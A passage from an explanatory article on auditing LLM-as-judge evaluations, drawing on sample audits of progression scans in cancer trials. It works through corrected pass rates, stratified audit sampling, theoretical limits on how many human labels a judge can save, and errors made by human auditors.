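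Stone and colleagues proposed a third method, which divides the central hazard ratio by the sites' hazard ratio in the sample. The sponsor accepts the sites' readings only if the sample indicates that this ratio is unlikely to be 1.25 or more in the full trial. In a trial of 500 patients, a sponsor that audited 200 would correctly accept unbiased readings 76% of the time. This rises to 96% with 300 patients and falls to 47% with 100, so a sponsor that ran a small audit would often need the full review anyway.

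### How regulators have used audits

FDA's cancer advisers discussed sample audits in July 2012. According to Dodd's *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, they all agreed that FDA should consider the approach but did not recommend a specific method. They also wanted to keep the threat of a full review, because the prospect of an audit could itself discourage bias. Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that they thought full reviews might still be necessary for some tumour types and trial sizes.

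The European Medicines Agency's *Appendix 1 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2012) lists the early and late discrepancy rates as ways to investigate bias. Under it, a sponsor can avoid a full review if an audit supports the absence of bias, but should first seek advice on each trial because there was little practical experience.

FDA took a similar position in its 2018 guidance on cancer endpoints. A sponsor may audit a random sample of scans if it writes a detailed plan in advance that includes how it will detect bias. If the audit cannot exclude bias, the sponsor has to arrange a blinded review of all the scans. A central review may be unnecessary in a blinded trial, or in a large trial with a robust effect and supporting analyses that suggest no investigator bias.

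Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and completed trials. Dodd describes an FDA comparison of both 2011 methods on 26 trials, which showed that audits were feasible. But in one trial, of carcinoid tumours, the comparison of discrepancy rates consistently missed a bias it should have detected.

### Correcting a judge's score

A developer can audit a judge in much the same way. It draws a random sample of each candidate's outputs and mixes them together. Human graders then apply the judge's rubric without knowing which model wrote an output or what verdict the judge gave. For each candidate, the developer calculates

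corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs − (judge's pass rate in the audit − human pass rate in the audit).

The part in brackets is the judge's mean error for that candidate. This correction is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that the correction is unbiased if the reliable labels are correct.

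Suppose a judge grades 10,000 outputs from a related model and 10,000 from an unrelated rival, and people audit 400 of each.

| | Judge's relative | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 86% | 82% |
| Wrong passes in the audit | 36 (9%) | 20 (5%) |
| Wrong fails in the audit | 8 (2%) | 12 (3%) |
| Judge's mean error | +7 points | +2 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 79% | 80% |

The relative's four-point lead disappears, and the rival is now one point ahead. To see whether that lead means anything, let *w* be the share of wrong passes, *v* the share of wrong fails and *n* the size of the audit. The standard error of the judge's mean error is

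√{[*w* + *v* − (*w* − *v*)²] / *n*}.

The standard errors are 1.6 points for the relative and 1.4 for the rival, or about 2.1 points for the difference. Allowing for the limited number of judged outputs raises the last figure to about 2.2. The 95% interval for the rival's lead runs from about −3.3 to 5.3 points, so neither model is clearly better.

The result looked much more certain before the audit. The four-point gap in the judge's scores had a standard error of only 0.5 points, because that figure accounted for chance in the selection of test tasks but not for the judge's mistakes.

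The audit provides evidence of differential error. The judge's errors favored its relative over the rival by five points, with an interval from 0.8 to 9.2. But to establish a one-point lead, the developer would need to audit about 7,100 outputs per candidate, no matter how many the judge had graded.

### Why each candidate needs its own correction

To save money, a developer might audit both candidates together and subtract the judge's average error from both scores. In the example, the average error is 4.5 points, so the scores become 81.5% and 77.5%. The relative still leads by four points, because subtracting the same number from both scores does not change the gap.

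A more elaborate pooled correction can make the result worse. Across the two audits, the judge missed 34% of failures and wrongly failed 3.1% of good outputs. The developer could apply these rates to both candidates, using the earlier formula for reported failure rates. The corrected scores would be 82.7% for the relative and 76.3% for the rival, widening the false lead to 6.4 points.

Separate corrections take a lot of human work because each new candidate needs its own audit. Auditing 400 outputs from each of twenty candidates would take 8,000 human verdicts. The developer also cannot safely reuse a correction after changing the judge's version or instructions, or the mix of tasks, since any of these can change the judge's errors. If the developer repeatedly uses the audit results to choose between versions of a candidate, it needs a fresh sample for the final score, just as it needs sealed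 cases for a release test.

### Which outputs to audit

Rechecking only the outputs that a judge failed misses the ones it wrongly passed. In the example, the corrected rates would be 88% and 85%, and the relative would keep a three-point lead. Stone and colleagues avoid this problem in trials by sampling separately from patients with and without a reported progression, within each treatment group.

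Auditing only the outputs on which two judges disagree misses the errors they share, as with the split decisions described earlier. Suppose a second judge also passes two-thirds of the relative's wrongly passed outputs, but only two-fifths of the rival's, and disagrees with the first judge on all the wrong fails. People who graded only the disagreements would find wrong passes equal to 3% of each candidate's outputs. The corrected rates would be 85% for the relative and 82% for the rival, again with the relative ahead. The developer therefore has to sample agreements too.

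It does not have to sample everything at the same rate. In a two-stage audit, the developer first grades a small random sample to find out where the judge makes most of its mistakes, then spends most of the remaining effort there. For a given type of output, the most efficient number of audits is proportional to

*W* × √[*e* × (1 − *e*)],

where *W* is that type's share of all outputs and *e* is the judge's error rate on it. This simple version assumes that all the judge's errors are in the same direction, such as wrong passes.

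Suppose a fifth of a candidate's outputs are long reports, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of them but only 2% of the shorter outputs. With 400 audits, the developer should audit about 180 long reports and 220 shorter outputs. The standard error of the judge's mean error is then 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of 400. A simple random sample would need about 680 audits for the same precision.

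The developer then has to weight the audit results to match the original mix of outputs. In this example, the judge's true error rate is 7.6%, but an unweighted average of the 400 audits would give 14.6% because long reports are heavily over-represented. The first stage also has to cover every candidate and both kinds of verdict, or the developer may miss the outputs where the errors are concentrated.

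Some recent correction methods also allow for uneven errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's score from the rates at which the judge passes good and bad outputs. In a stratified version, these rates can differ between groups of outputs. But if the judge treats candidates differently within a group, the developer still needs separate rates for each candidate.

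### How little human labelling a judge can save

With 800 human verdicts alone, the standard error of the estimated gap between the two models would have been about 2.9 points. Adding 20,000 judge verdicts reduced it to 2.2, which is like having 1.7 times as many human verdicts. Even unlimited judge verdicts would barely reduce it further.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this kind of saving has a general limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones on a candidate's outputs. An unbiased correction can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most

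1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ² is 0.41 for the relative, so the factor is at most 1.7. For the rival, ρ² is 0.55 and the factor is at most 2.2. The gain for the relative is small even though the judge agrees with people on 89% of its outputs. Most of that agreement gives little information, because a judge that passed every output would agree with people on 79%.

The main theorem concerns candidates that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. To match the precision of 1,000 human verdicts, the developer would need at least 500, even if it ran the judge on millions of outputs.

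Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are correct 88% of the time. The limit applies because 88% is below 90%. It would not apply if checking an answer were much easier than producing one and the judge's verdicts were correct 98% of the time.

The experiments by Dorner and colleagues produced smaller savings than the theory allows. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a judge rarely saved more than half the labels, and only when a state-of-the-art model judged much weaker ones. Developers therefore save the fewest labels when they test their newest models, which is also when they most need a reliable comparison.

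High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking without an audit. A judge that gives the correct verdict on 95% of each candidate's outputs can still overrate one candidate by five points and underrate another by five, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true gap is more than ten points. For models two points apart, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time on each.

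In an extreme case, an uncorrected judge reverses the ranking completely. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades two candidates by its own answers. Both candidates get those questions right and some of the others, for totals of 85% and 90%. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge's, so the judge gives the first candidate 95% and the second 90%. Dorner and colleagues also found that the order of ten leading real models changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answers.

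The proof covers unbiased methods that use only the verdicts. A method could do better by accepting some bias or using information about the tasks, but its accuracy would then depend on further assumptions. Corrections can also do more than save labels. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a statistical model that allowed for bias in a Llama judge's pairwise choices raised the share of the best items found from 50% to 61%, with a limit of 120 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons more carefully raised the share to 82%, but this helped only after the bias was corrected.

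### When the human graders are wrong

All these corrections rely on the human verdict being correct, but experts disagree. *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?* covers 1,724 cancer patients whose scans were assessed by two readers. For 21% of patients, the readers disagreed on whether the cancer had progressed, and for 41% they disagreed on the date of progression.

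Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the standard*, compared site and central readings of 20,908 cases from 39 trials sponsored by Merck, where most of the team worked. The readings disagreed on progression in 17.7% of cases, and the rate was almost the same in open-label trials (17.8%) and double-blind trials (17.6%). This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of reading scans, but it does not rule out bias in the open-label trials, because the team did not compare the treatment groups.

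Random mistakes by human auditors shrink the measured gap between candidates, as a judge's errors do when they are equally common for every candidate. If auditors get a random 10% of verdicts wrong, true failure rates of 30% and 20% appear as 34% and 26%, even in a large audit. A preference that auditors share is worse because it can favour one candidate. If auditors overrate long answers, the corrected scores will shift in favour of long answers, and auditing more outputs will not remove this bias.

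A developer can reduce random mistakes with double readings and repeat checks, as some endpoint committees do. The central reviews in the Merck trials used both. However, every extra reading leaves less money for auditing new outputs.

Audits by different people may not be comparable. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by experts, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. If new auditors are stricter than the old ones, a new candidate will look worse than it should. The developer can check for this by having the new auditors grade some of the earlier candidates' outputs.

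Human auditors also need to be blind to the judge's verdicts. People who see an automated verdict before forming their own tend to follow it, especially in doubtful cases, and this hides the errors the audit is meant to find. Suppose the auditors in the main example had seen the judge's verdicts and accepted a third of the wrong ones. The measured error would fall from 7 points to 4.7 for the relative and from 2 to 1.3 for the rival. The corrected scores would be 81.3% for the relative and 80.7% for the rival, putting the relative ahead again.

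Reviewers may be influenced even without seeing a verdict. The clinicians in the scribe audit, for example, may have been influenced by knowing that each item was a suspected error. It is safer to give auditors the output and the rubric with no suggested errors, and to record their verdicts before showing them anything from the judge. If they then want to change a verdict, the developer can keep both versions and use the first for the correction.
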